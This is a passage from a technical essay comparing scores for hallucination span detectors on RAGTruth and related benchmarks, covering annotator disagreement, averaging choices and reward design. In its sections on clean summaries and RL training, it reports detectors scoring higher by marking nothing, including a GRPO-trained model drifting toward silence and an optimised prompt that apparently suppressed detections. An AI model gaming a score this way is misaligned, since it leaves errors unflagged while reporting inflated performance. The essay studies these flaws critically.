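| Y | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.43 and 0.43 | 0.43 |

Detector Y has the higher average F1, but X has the higher average IoU. Converting F1 to IoU leaves scores of 0 and 1 unchanged and lowers everything in between. Averaged IoU therefore favours a detector that is exact on some summaries and useless on others over one that is roughly right on all of them. In this example, the order reverses whenever Y's constant F1 lies between 0.50 and 0.67. Pooling the characters of all summaries removes the problem, because each detector then has only one F1 and one IoU.

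For the same reason, the formula can't reliably convert a published average F1 into an average IoU. When Belikova and Rykov scored single annotators against the majority of the others, F1 averaged 0.653. The formula gives an IoU of 0.48 for that value, but the actual average IoU was 0.561.

Switching to IoU can reverse the order of two detectors only if their averages are close and their error patterns differ. At the top of SHAM-Bench's word-level ranking, the model trained on RAGTruth and GPT-5-mini are only 0.02 apart, so IoU could reverse their order. Detectors separated by larger gaps should generally stay in the same order.

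### Published results on RAGTruth's summaries

The test set contains 900 summaries, and Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, calculate that 2.9% of their characters are hallucinated. A detector that marked every character would have an F1 of 5.6%, which is the baseline for the scores below. All scores are percentages except in the last column, which divides recall by precision. Because recall and precision have the same numerator, this ratio is the number of characters the detector marked for each character the annotators marked.

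| Detector | Reported by | Precision | Recall | F1 | Marked ÷ gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2025 and 2026** | | | | | |
| RL4HS, 14 billion parameters | Dong and colleagues | 64.2 | 52.3 | 57.6 | 0.8 |
| SOPO, 4 billion | Dong and colleagues | 70.1 | 46.2 | 55.7 | 0.7 |
| o3, prompted | Dong and colleagues | 40.7 | 60.1 | 48.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Yamada and Arase | 64.1 | 37.9 | 47.6 | 0.6 |
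| Qwen3-4B, no special training | Dong and colleagues | 44.0 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 1.1 |
| LettuceDetect, large | Kovács and Recski | 60.2 | 35.5 | 44.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | Dong and colleagues | 33.0 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 2.0 |
| Masked-word model | Yamada and Arase | 42.8 | 38.0 | 40.3 | 0.9 |
| LettuceDetect, base | Kovács and Recski | 53.0 | 28.1 | 36.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5, prompted | Dong and colleagues | 24.9 | 68.4 | 36.5 | 2.7 |
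| **Original results, 2024** | | | | | |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | Niu and colleagues | 52.4 | 30.8 | 38.8 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | Niu and colleagues | 14.7 | 65.4 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | Niu and colleagues | 6.1 | 33.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 |

RL4HS and SOPO are the two detectors trained with reinforcement learning. In SOPO's training, a larger model generates feedback on weak attempts and a leading question, without revealing the answer. The masked-word model hides each word of the summary and predicts it from the source. It marks the word as hallucinated if it cannot recover it with confidence.

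The last column separates the detectors more clearly than F1 does. Most of the detectors trained on RAGTruth mark less text than the annotators did, while the prompted models mark more. GPT-5 marked 2.7 times as many characters as the annotators and scored below both the smaller GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model used without fine-tuning. Neither is probably better than GPT-5 at checking a summary against an article. GPT-5-mini found almost as much of the gold text as GPT-5 did, and Qwen3-4B found a good deal less, but both marked less text overall, and the gain in precision more than made up for what they missed.

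Some of the text GPT-5 marked may also have contained real errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's original annotators missed a substantial number of hallucinations, and describes two re-annotated versions. One of them, RAGTruth++, covers 408 of the test examples and marks their hallucinations much more completely. A detector scored against the original labels loses precision when it marks an error the annotators missed, and it loses more for longer errors.

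Small differences in the table mean little. Niu and colleagues did not include span scoring in their published code, so Kovács and Recski wrote their own. Dong and colleagues ran their detector, SOPO, and a standard reinforcement-learning baseline ten times each on all 2,700 test responses. SOPO led by 3.85 points on average (95% interval 1.33 to 6.57). An interval for the 900 summaries alone would probably be wider, because most of them contain no hallucinations and the score depends on a few thousand hallucinated words. The 1.9-point gap between RL4HS and SOPO is therefore no basis for preferring either.

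These figures also aren't comparable with the word-level scores that Huang and Lane report for the same 900 summaries. Huang and Lane give the Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth 0.835 and LettuceDetect 0.695, which are roughly twice the scores in the table and rank the two detectors in the opposite order. The scores are higher because Huang and Lane average over summaries, most of which are clean, while the table uses pooled characters, not because the detectors improved.

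## Why two careful annotators mark different spans

Every character-level score treats the annotators' span as correct and any other boundary as a mistake. For RAGTruth's ultrasound error, the annotators marked a 58-character phrase, "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", so a detector that marks only "20 and 32" scores 0.27.

The numbers are wrong only in combination with "the best", because the source does recommend weeks 20 to 32 for good pictures. Changing the numbers to 24 and 30 fixes the sentence, and so does changing "the best" to "good". Two annotators who both look for the smallest wrong phrase could therefore mark different ones, which would give them an F1 of 0 against each other. The reason that Niu and colleagues print beside the span compares the model's whole phrase with the source's sentence about the best pictures, so the annotator apparently saw the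 combination as the conflict.

### Three conventions

An annotator can mark the smallest wrong phrase, the whole unsupported claim, or everything that a correction would change. Annotators differ in this choice even within one dataset. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that for the same error, some people mark a noun, some the full noun phrase, and some the entire sentence.

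In the council example, the choice of convention hardly affects which span is marked for the invented claim about families, because the phrase is both the smallest wrong unit and the whole claim, and a correction would remove it along with the comma before it. The choice matters more for the wrong number, where the smallest wrong phrase is "40" but the whole claim is "It will close 40 schools by June". The table shows the character-level F1 of the three detectors under each convention.

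| Convention | Gold characters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest wrong phrase | 33 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Whole unsupported claim | 63 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Everything a correction changes | 35 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Detector B leads C by 0.25 under the first convention and ties with it under the second, although neither detector's marks have changed. The example suggests that conflicts with the source cause more disagreement about span boundaries than additions to it do. In RAGTruth, additions are considerably more common than conflicts, which limits the effect on scores.

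The third convention also depends on who makes the correction. Liu and colleagues reprint an answer in which a model gave *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* (1993) as David Sandberg's first film and added that it won the Palme d'Or. The annotator replaced the title and year with *Lights Out* (2016) and deleted the sentence about the prize. Someone looking for false statements might have kept that sentence, since *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, but once the title changed, it would have wrongly credited *Lights Out* with the prize.

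### What detailed instructions achieve

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) tried to settle which words to mark. They asked annotators to mark the smallest spans that would have to change for a text to agree with its source, leaving out any word that did not need to change.

Their guidelines illustrate the rule with a news article about a 34-year-old skier who had set the world record twice. If a summary describes him as "now in his twenties", the annotator marks only "twenties". If it says he set the record "more than twice", the annotator marks "more than".

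Some cases needed their own rule. In replies to a conversation about bowling, annotators leave the remark "it is pretty hard" unmarked if the reply also gives information from the source, but mark all of it as a hallucination if it is the entire reply.

CH-Wang and colleagues had 17 annotators practise on 50 examples from each of three tasks, then revised the guidelines in response to the annotators' mistakes. Three people then annotated each text, and they still disagreed about boundaries. In a restaurant description, one annotator marked "high rated" and another marked only "high", which gives an F1 of 0.57 even though both had found the same error. In a news summary, one marked "The taxi driver" and another continued into "was not at fault".

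CH-Wang and colleagues say that annotators generally agreed on what was wrong and differed on where the error began and ended, but they support this with selected examples rather than a count. Their annotators also disagreed on whether a text contained any hallucination at all, which differences over boundaries can't explain. Agreement on that question, corrected for chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect), was 0.55 for restaurant descriptions, 0.50 for conversations and only 0.39 for news summaries.

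To get one set of gold spans, CH-Wang and colleagues kept every token that at least two of the three annotators had marked. This is a sensible way to remove one person's slips, but it can produce a span that nobody chose. Suppose three people marked "close 40", "40 schools" and "close 40 schools by June" in the council summary. The majority span would be "close 40 schools". Liu and colleagues found a stranger case in the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM, whose standard labels also follow the majority. The gold span covers only the first two characters of the three-character word for "producer", even though the person described was a producer.

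### How often annotators agree

Niu and colleagues report that RAGTruth's two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. The agreement on responses is high even after allowing for chance. If each annotator had flagged 43% of responses, the share in the finished dataset, they would have agreed on about 51% by chance. Agreement of 91.8% then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83, far above what CH-Wang and colleagues obtained.

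The second figure is hard to use because Niu and colleagues don't define it. An annotator who marked "20 and 32" would agree with one who marked the full 58 characters if any overlap counted as agreement, but not if the spans had to be identical. The figure is unlikely to be the share of characters on which both annotators made the same decision, because only a few percent of the text is hallucinated and the unmarked text would push agreement above 90%.

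Only considerable differences led to a third review, so smaller boundary differences may have gone into the gold spans unresolved. Niu and colleagues also give no rule for how much text to mark, which may be why the gold span is 11 characters long for one conflict over figures and 58 for another.

Disagreement between annotators is easier to see in Mu-SHROOM because it keeps each annotator's marks. Belikova and Rykov used its English test set, which has 154 answers and 1,665 sets of marks, or about eleven annotators per answer. They found 6,280 pairs of annotators who had both marked something in an answer but had not marked the same text, which is about three-quarters of the roughly 8,200 pairs in total.

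In 1,403 of the differing pairs (22.3%), one annotator's marks lay inside the other's and both had marked the same number of separate spans. These are the pairs in which the annotators are most likely to have found the same errors but drawn the boundaries differently. But some of them may still disagree about what is wrong. Someone who marks only the year in "the 1993 film" may believe the rest of the phrase is correct.

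The 22.3% also leaves out some boundary disagreements. If two annotators shift a span in opposite directions, their spans overlap without nesting, and if one annotator splits an error in two, their span counts differ. The remaining 77.7% therefore includes both boundary differences and cases where the annotators found different errors. The task also differs from marking summaries, because Mu-SHROOM's annotators checked answers against Wikipedia rather than a single source text.

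Liu and colleagues tested whether people agree more when they correct text instead of marking spans. They asked 40 participants to correct 150 Chinese answers from Mu-SHROOM, changing no more than necessary. A word processor recorded the edits, and any deleted text counted as marked. Four people corrected each answer, two with the help of Google and two with GPT-4o. Average agreement per token was 0.756, compared with 0.462 for the original annotators.

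The participants also marked more text, and their marks were more stable. When Liu and colleagues required unanimity instead of agreement by half the annotators, 58% of the marked tokens remained in the rewritten answers, but only 15% in the original annotations. Part of this difference arises because up to six people marked each answer originally, and six people are less likely to be unanimous than four.

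The agreement figures need similar caution because they do not correct for chance. Two people who both delete most of an answer will agree on most of its tokens, whatever their reasons. The 0.462 is also suspiciously low, since annotators who tossed a coin for every token would average 0.50. The calculation may therefore leave out tokens that nobody marked. Asking for corrections probably focuses people's attention, but the true gain may well be smaller than reported.

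Agreement looks even worse in machine translation. Perrella and colleagues used four test sets in which three people had marked the errors in each translation. They treated one set of marks as gold and scored the other two as if they came from detectors, using MPP, which pairs the spans and gives each pair credit for its overlap. The human F1 scores ranged from 27.5 to 43.6 out of 100.

Perrella and colleagues found that the human annotators outscored every tested model by at least 4 points for English to German. In the other two language directions, the best models scored about the same as the humans. For Chinese to English, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.0, while the two humans scored 39.8 and 42.1.

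These scores combine disagreement about boundaries with disagreement about whether something is an error. Translation annotators also judge matters such as style, on which people probably disagree more than on whether an article contains a number. The range of 28 to 44 therefore doesn't predict scores for summaries, but it does show how low a competent person can score when evaluated as a detector.

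### The spans a detector missed

Huang and Lane's prompted GPT-5-mini overlapped 7,542 of SHAM-Bench's 10,066 gold spans, though its boundaries often differed from the annotators'. It identified at most that many of the marked errors, because any overlap counts. A detector that marked every sentence in full would overlap every gold span.

The instructions may partly explain why some of the detector's marks were too short. Huang and Lane prompt it to mark spans that are as short as possible. In one of their worked examples, the answer is "The capital of France is Berlin" and the correct output is "Berlin". Yet some of the benchmark's annotators marked broader spans, so a detector that followed the prompt perfectly would lose points on the texts they annotated.

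The detector marked no part of the remaining 2,524 gold spans. Huang and Lane had another model, GPT-5.4, sort these into five categories. It classed 64% as labelling errors, meaning the gold span itself was questionable. It classed the rest as overgeneralisations (14%), unsupported details (11%), facts attached to the wrong person or source (7%), and subjective language (3%).

A model's classification can't establish that a label is wrong, and there are several reasons to doubt this one. If it were correct, about 1,600 gold spans, or 16% of the total, would be questionable, and the detector would have touched 89% of the rest.

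The category includes text that the source directly supports, which is a plain mistake by the annotator, but also acceptable paraphrases, modest inferences, duplicate spans and fragments left over from awkward boundaries. Some of these reflect different standards. For example, RAGTruth's annotators marked the word "cooked" before "onions" because the recipe did not contain it. A judge who allows modest inferences could call that a labelling error, even though the annotators followed their definition.

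The judge may also miss the same problems as the detector, GPT-5-mini, because both models come from OpenAI. Huang and Lane acknowledge that no expert checked the categories and describe the proportions as approximate.

GPT-5.4 also judged only the gold spans that the detector had missed. Without its judgments on some of the 7,542 others, we cannot know how often it calls any gold span questionable. If it rejected half of those too, the 64% would explain little about why the detector missed the spans it did. The analysis also starts from gold spans, so it cannot find errors that the annotators failed to mark.

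The classification is still useful as a list of labels for people to check. Two people could estimate the true share of labelling errors to within about 10 percentage points by reading a random sample of 100 missed spans without seeing the model's verdicts.

### Whether noisy labels change the ranking

Huang and Lane concede that their datasets mix narrow and broad spans and that the quality of the labels varies widely. They believe that neither problem affects the ranking of detectors over the whole benchmark, but they do not test this.

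Random annotation mistakes probably don't change how detectors rank. If annotators accidentally marked a correct phrase in one summary out of twenty, every detector that rightly ignored those phrases would score lower by about the same amount.

Annotation conventions are systematic and affect some detectors more than others. Broad gold spans reward a detector that has learned the annotators' habits and penalise GPT-5-mini, which was instructed to mark as little as possible. Adding more data evens this out only if the conventions vary enough, but a large part of SHAM-Bench comes from RAGTruth. The top two detectors have such close word-level scores that this effect could decide their order.

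Some evidence from translation suggests that rankings depend on how people annotate. Perrella and colleagues scored programs from WMT's 2025 competition against annotators' marks under two schemes, MQM and ESA, and the order of the programs differed substantially. Average precision fell from 21.6 under MQM to 10.2 under ESA, while recall rose from 17.0 to 20.6. Earlier work had found that ESA annotators mark fewer errors, which would explain both changes. But the two sets of translations cover different languages, so the scheme may not be the only cause.

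*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that label noise reduces detection performance, and criticises existing test sets for lacking realistic noise. This is a good reason not to treat noise as harmless, but it doesn't contradict Huang and Lane, because noise could lower every detector's performance without changing their ranking.

The ranking is therefore most reliable where the gaps between scores are large. PsiloQA's word-level score is less than half the leader's, and no plausible change in annotation convention would put it first. For detectors a few points apart, the ranking may reflect which annotators' habits each detector happens to share.

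### How high a score can go

Disagreement also limits how well even a perfect detector can score. Suppose that half of all annotators would mark the ultrasound error as "20 and 32" and half would mark the full 58 characters, and that nothing in the text reveals which kind produced the gold span. A detector that always chooses the short span scores 1.0 half of the time and 0.27 the other half:

expected F1 = ½ × 1.00 + ½ × 0.27 ≈ 0.63

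Always choosing the long span gives the same average score as always choosing the short one. A compromise span of 23 characters around the numbers would do worse, scoring about 0.56 against the short version and 0.57 against the long one. No detector can average more than 0.63 on such an error, however accurately it checks the summary against the source.

The limit disappears if the detector can predict the convention. If a test set always uses the long form, a detector trained on the same annotators' marks could learn to use it too and score 1.0. The highest possible score therefore depends on how consistent the annotators are and how well the detector can predict their habits, so no single limit applies to the task.

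One annotator's score against the others is a useful reference point for a detector's score, but not a strict upper limit. In Mu-SHROOM, a single annotator compared with the majority of the rest has a character-level F1 of 0.653, and only 0.288 if the boundaries must be identical. A detector that predicted the majority's marks well could beat both figures, because the majority's marks are less erratic than any one annotator's.

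CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal states as input, to predict the majority marks of three annotators. They also had another professional annotator mark the test set after studying the training data and doing a practice round with feedback. Their score gives partial credit for overlapping spans. On news summaries, the best probe scored 0.55 and the new annotator 0.40. Both scored 0.56 on restaurant descriptions, and on conversations the probe scored 0.81 and the annotator 0.84.

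The probe had learned from more than 3,000 summaries with the majority's marks, so it could learn the annotators' conventions as well as their judgements. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that it understood the news better than the expert did. But checking a summary against a long article is hard for people too, and the expert had trouble even when span boundaries didn't matter. When the task was only to identify which summaries contained a hallucination, the expert's F1 was 0.55 and the best probe's was 0.75.

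A human score of this kind would help interpret the results on RAGTruth, where the best detector in Dong and colleagues' comparison reached a character-level F1 of 57.6% on summaries. That detector is close to human performance if a second annotator would score 60% against the gold spans, but far below it if the annotator would score 85%. Niu and colleagues had two independent sets of marks for every response, but they published only the two agreement rates.

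## Clean summaries and the choice of average

Most of RAGTruth's summaries contain no hallucination. When a detector correctly leaves such a summary unmarked, F1 is undefined, so evaluators have to assign a score. That score and the method of averaging over summaries can determine whether a detector that never marks anything ranks near the top or last.

### Scoring an empty set

If the detector marks nothing, precision requires dividing by zero. The same happens to recall if the annotators marked nothing. Perrella and colleagues set the undefined value to 1 in both cases, with these results:

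| Annotators marked | Detector marked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | Something | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Something | Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the F1 in the first row depends on the convention. In the other two rows, F1 is 0 without any special rule, because the two sides share no characters.

There is less agreement on precision and recall. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes WMT's convention for translations, which sets both to 0 if only the detector or only the annotators marked something. F1 stays the same, but precision averaged over texts can change a lot. If 77% of the texts are clean, a detector that marks nothing has an average precision of 1.00 under the first convention and 0.77 under the second.

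### Pooling or averaging

Micro-averaging pools the counts from all summaries and computes one F1, as if the summaries were one long text. Macro-averaging computes an F1 for each summary and takes the mean. Suppose a test set consists of the council summary and three clean summaries, each 110 characters long, and a detector scores 1 on a clean summary if it marks nothing.

| Detector | Macro-averaged F1 | Micro-averaged F1 |
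|---|---|---|
| Marks nothing | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| A, with no false alarms | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| C, with no false alarms | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| C, plus one character of a clean summary | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| C, plus all of a clean summary | 0.68 | 0.26 |

Under macro-averaging, wrongly marking a single character in a clean summary puts detector C below a detector that marks nothing, and marking the entire summary lowers the score no more than marking that one character. Under micro-averaging, a detector gets no credit for leaving a clean summary unmarked, and false alarms lower its score according to their length.

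The two averages also call for different levels of caution. Suppose the probability that a summary contains an error is p, and the detector's marks would earn an average F1 of f if it does. Under macro-averaging, marking the summary earns p × f on average and leaving it unmarked earns 1 − p, so marking pays only if:

p > 1 ÷ (1 + f)

With perfect boundaries, marking a span improves the expected score only if the detector's confidence that there is an error is above 50%. If its marks typically score 0.5, that threshold rises to 67%. Disagreements over boundaries therefore increase the incentive to mark nothing, even when the detector is right about the error.

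The threshold is much lower under micro-averaging. Marking one more character that has probability p of being hallucinated adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score if p is greater than half the current F1. For example, a detector with a pooled F1 of 0.50 gains from marking any character that is more than 25% likely to be hallucinated.

Macro-averaging does have advantages, since it reflects how people read summaries, one at a time, and prevents a few very long errors from dominating the result. Micro-averaged scores also depend on the proportion of clean summaries, because removing them from the test set removes their false alarms and raises precision. Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by separately reporting the share of clean summaries that the detector left unmarked and its average F1 on the summaries that contain hallucinations.

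### The score for marking nothing

About 70% of the summaries in the full RAGTruth dataset are clean. In the test set, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, count 696 clean summaries and 204 hallucinated ones, so 77.3% are clean. If marking nothing in a clean summary scores 1, a detector that never marks anything has a macro-averaged F1 of 0.773.

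Huang and Lane use the same 900 summaries in SHAM-Bench and report average F1 scores, but they do not say how they score a clean text that a detector leaves unmarked. Their results make it fairly clear that such a text receives credit. On texts without hallucinations, a prompted Qwen3-4B averaged 0.13 when it answered directly and 0.67 when it reasoned first. Marking a clean text scores zero, so this credit must come from texts that the model left unmarked. If unmarked clean texts also scored zero, no detector could have averaged more than 0.227 on RAGTruth's summaries.

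The scores also look like averages over individual texts. LettuceDetect's summarisation score of 0.541 equals the average of its scores on the three summary datasets, weighted by the number of summaries in each. Pooled F1 scores would not normally combine that way.

The first row of the next table is therefore inferred from the share of clean texts, and Huang and Lane do not report it. The other rows are their word-level scores on the three RAGTruth tasks.

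| Detector | Summaries | Question answering | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks nothing (inferred) | 0.773 | 0.817 | 0.357 |
| Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth | 0.835 | 0.865 | 0.654 |
| FAVA | 0.761 | 0.695 | 0.243 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, optimised prompt | 0.746 | 0.790 | 0.360 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.695 | 0.833 | 0.614 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.541 | 0.603 | 0.528 |
| PsiloQA | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.089 |

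On summaries, only the model trained on RAGTruth beats the detector that marks nothing. Its score of 0.835 is still compatible with modest performance on the summaries that contain errors. If the model left all 696 clean summaries unmarked, its average F1 on the other 204 was only 0.27. If it wrongly marked some clean summaries, its average on the other 204 must have been higher, but the combined score doesn't show which happened.

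Results for OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, show how this can mislead someone trying to improve a detector. Huang and Lane used a program to search for a prompt that raised F1, with five examples per task. The new prompt raised the model's score from 0.594 to 0.746 on summaries and from 0.538 to 0.790 on question answering, the best question-answering result of any prompted detector. On business descriptions, where clean texts are less common, the score fell from 0.495 to 0.360, almost exactly the score for marking nothing. The sentence-level score there is also 0.36, although detectors that find errors usually score higher by sentence than by word. The optimised prompt therefore probably led the model to mark almost nothing on RAGTruth.

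A useful detector can also score lower than one that flags nothing. According to response-level results that Dong and colleagues reprint, LettuceDetect flagged 55.9% of the hallucinated summaries with a precision of 64.0%, or about 114 hallucinated and 64 clean summaries. Each false alarm loses a full point compared with flagging nothing, so the 114 hallucinated summaries would need an average F1 above 0.56 to make up the loss.

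These counts do not quite match SHAM-Bench, however. They imply that LettuceDetect left 632 clean summaries unmarked, which alone would contribute 0.702 to its score, slightly more than the 0.695 total that Huang and Lane report. Huang and Lane may have formatted the model's input differently and got more false alarms as a result.

### Deleting detections at random

Perrella and colleagues tested whether averaging favours detectors that mark too little. They prompted four language models to mark errors in translations, then randomly deleted some of the marks. Deleting marks this way lowers recall and, on average, leaves precision unchanged, so a sound score should fall.

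Deleting more marks lowered micro-averaged F1 but raised macro-averaged F1 under all three span-matching rules tested. When a detector has made one false mark in a clean translation, deleting it raises that translation's score from 0 to 1. Deleting the only correct mark in another translation loses whatever F1 that mark had earned, which is often well below 1.

They then exploited this by deleting the marks from every translation where a detector had found only one error. This raised macro-averaged F1 further, but the micro-averaged score stayed close to what random deletion would have produced.

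The effect depends on the share of texts that are clean. In the translation test sets, that share ranges from 18.9% to 77%, so RAGTruth's summaries are at the upper end. Nobody has published the same test on summaries, but the arithmetic is identical.

The choice of average also changed the ranking of the 13 programs that Perrella and colleagues compared on translations from WMT's 2025 competition. AutoLQA41 ranked first under macro-averaging and last under micro-averaging with all three matching rules. Its micro-averaged recall under MPP was 5.8%, the lowest of the 13. Qwen3 235B had the highest recall, 31.5%, and ranked first under micro-averaged MPP but tenth under macro-averaged MPP. The three programs with the lowest recall took the top three macro-averaged places.

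Lyu and colleagues report a less artificial case. xCOMET, a program that marks translation errors, gives each span a confidence score. Without a filter, it marked about 104,000 spans in a test set where humans had marked 24,500. Discarding every span scored below 1.0 raised its macro-averaged F1 from 0.302 to 0.560. Some of this gain was probably real, since xCOMET had marked far too many spans and the filter removed the least certain ones. But xCOMET's agreement with human rankings of translation systems fell from 0.757 to 0.657, so the filter also removed useful information.

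### Giving partial credit on clean texts

Another problem with the all-or-nothing penalty on clean texts, according to Lyu and colleagues, is that it treats minor and severe false alarms as equally bad. A detector that marks one correct comma in a clean summary gets an F1 of 0, the same as if it had marked the whole summary. Their proposed metric, SoftF1, compares the number of disputed characters with the length of the text.

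Their formula gives each character a severity of 1 for a major error and 0.5 for a minor one. RAGTruth doesn't grade errors by severity, so every marked character can count as 1. Let L be the length of the summary and D the number of characters that only one side marked. The formula then becomes:

soft precision = 1 − D ÷ (L + |P|)

soft recall = 1 − D ÷ (L + |G|)

SoftF1 is the harmonic mean of the two. On a clean summary, every character that the detector marks is disputed. If it marks m characters, soft precision is L ÷ (L + m) and soft recall is 1 − m ÷ L. For a clean summary of 110 characters, the scores are:

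| Characters marked | F1 | Soft precision | Soft recall | SoftF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 55 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 110 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Lyu and colleagues checked this behaviour by inserting up to six false errors, one at a time, into human annotations of translations. On clean translations, F1 fell after only 17.3% of the additions, because it drops to 0 after the first and cannot fall further. SoftF1 fell after every addition, although this does not show that the size of the penalty is sensible.

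The penalty is often very small, because L appears in both denominators. A long text therefore keeps the score close to 1 even when the marks are poor. The council summary has 110 characters, 33 of them hallucinated:

| Detector | F1 | SoftF1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marks nothing | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| A | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Marks everything | 0.46 | 0.54 |

SoftF1 ranks detector A below a detector that marks nothing, even though A caught the error in the number of schools. A matched two gold characters but also marked eight correct ones, which increased the number of disputed characters.

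On RAGTruth's summaries, a detector that marks nothing would score even higher on SoftF1 than on macro-averaged F1. About 2.9% of all characters in the test summaries are hallucinated. If summaries with and without hallucinations are about equally long, roughly 13% of the characters in those with hallucinations are hallucinated. A detector that marks nothing would score about 0.88 on those summaries and 1 on the clean ones, and average about 0.97.

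The published SoftF1 scores are compressed in the same way. Lyu and colleagues had four language models each generate 256 possible annotations per translation, then compared five methods of choosing one. SoftF1 ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 across these methods and models, while F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.58.

The best method also depended on which score was used. With Llama 3.3, choosing the annotation with the highest average SoftF1 against the other candidates gave a SoftF1 of 0.932 and an F1 of 0.513. Choosing the annotation to which the model assigned the highest probability gave 0.919 and 0.531. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that SoftF1 naturally favours a method that optimises SoftF1, and that they had no neutral metric for deciding which method was better.

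### Training a detector on span F1

The convention for clean texts also matters when researchers use span F1 to train a detector. Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train RL4HS, one of the two detectors with the highest character-level F1 on RAGTruth's summaries. The reward for each attempt was its character-level F1, or 1 if both the detector and the annotators marked nothing.

They began with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard training method. The model makes 16 attempts at the same text. A program calculates each attempt's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

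Su and colleagues found that attempts that marked nothing had higher advantages on average than attempts that marked something. An empty list earns the full reward on a clean text, but on a hallucinated text the model has to find the error and get its boundaries right. As training went on, precision stayed high while recall gradually fell, even though the training data gave equal weight to hallucinated and clean texts.

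Paying less for silence seems an obvious remedy, but it has no effect under GRPO. Suppose 12 of the 16 attempts at a clean text mark nothing and each earns a reward of c, while the other four earn 0. The average reward is 0.75c and the standard deviation is about 0.43c. The advantage of a silent attempt is therefore:

(c − 0.75c) ÷ 0.43c ≈ 0.58

The c cancels out, so the advantage is the same whether silence earns 1 or 0.1. Su and colleagues instead multiply clean texts' advantages by 0.5 after this calculation, so these texts influence training half as much. They call the modified method Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO).

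They also tried a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, so that lowering the reward for silence would have an effect. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the three RAGTruth tasks.

| Training method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| CAPO | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| Variant, silence earns 1.0 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 53.1 |
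| Variant, silence earns 0.5 | 62.2 | 49.4 | 54.7 |
| Variant, silence earns 0.1 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 52.5 |

Lowering the reward for marking nothing made the detector mark more, which raised recall and lowered precision. The earlier threshold formula predicts this direction. If marking nothing earns γ instead of 1, marking has the higher expected score when p > γ ÷ (γ + f), where f is the score that marks typically earn. With f at 0.5, the threshold for p is 67% when γ is 1, 50% when γ is 0.5, and 17% when γ is 0.1.

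CAPO did not improve F1 on summaries. In Su and colleagues' results, recall rose from 40.9% to 42.3% but precision fell from 68.7% to 64.4%, so F1 was almost unchanged, going from 51.2% to 50.9%. Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller model and got an F1 of 53.2% on summaries with both methods. The gain in Su and colleagues' average comes from the other two tasks.

The drift towards marking nothing was also limited. The GRPO model became cautious, but its recall on summaries was still higher than that of the same model after ordinary supervised training (40.9% against 38.2%).

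Dong and colleagues, who reward silence on clean texts in the same way, argue that scaling advantages after normalisation is mathematically unsound because the advantages in a group should average zero, and scaling some more than others breaks this. The objection is valid for factors that differ between attempts at the same text, such as a penalty for long answers, but it does not seem to apply to CAPO as Su and colleagues describe it. CAPO's factor depends on whether the text is clean, which is the same for all 16 attempts, so it multiplies all their advantages by the same number and the average remains zero.

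### Which average the RAGTruth papers use

Except for SHAM-Bench, the main papers on RAGTruth pool characters, so a detector that marks nothing gets an F1 of 0. Su and colleagues say they use RAGTruth's dataset-level F1. Dong and colleagues report that the original benchmark and LettuceDetect use micro-averaging.

| Source | F1 on summaries | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Pooled characters | Pooled over three tasks |
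| Kovács and Recski | Pooled characters | Pooled over three tasks |
| Su and colleagues | Pooled characters | Average of three task scores |
| Dong and colleagues | Pooled characters | Pooled over three tasks |
| Huang and Lane | Average over summaries, by word | Average of six task scores |

Averaging over tasks has a much smaller effect than averaging over summaries. Dong and colleagues recalculated the overall scores of RL4HS by pooling all three tasks. They also adjusted for the fact that Su and colleagues had used 875 of the 900 question-answering test examples. The 7-billion-parameter version's score rose from 55.9% to 56.9%, and the 14-billion-parameter version's score stayed at 58.3%.

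The label "macro-averaged" is ambiguous because papers use it for averages that treat clean texts differently. Dong and colleagues apply it to RL4HS's average of three task scores, each computed from pooled characters, which gives no credit for leaving a clean text unmarked. Perrella and colleagues use it for an average over individual texts, where leaving a clean text unmarked earns full credit.

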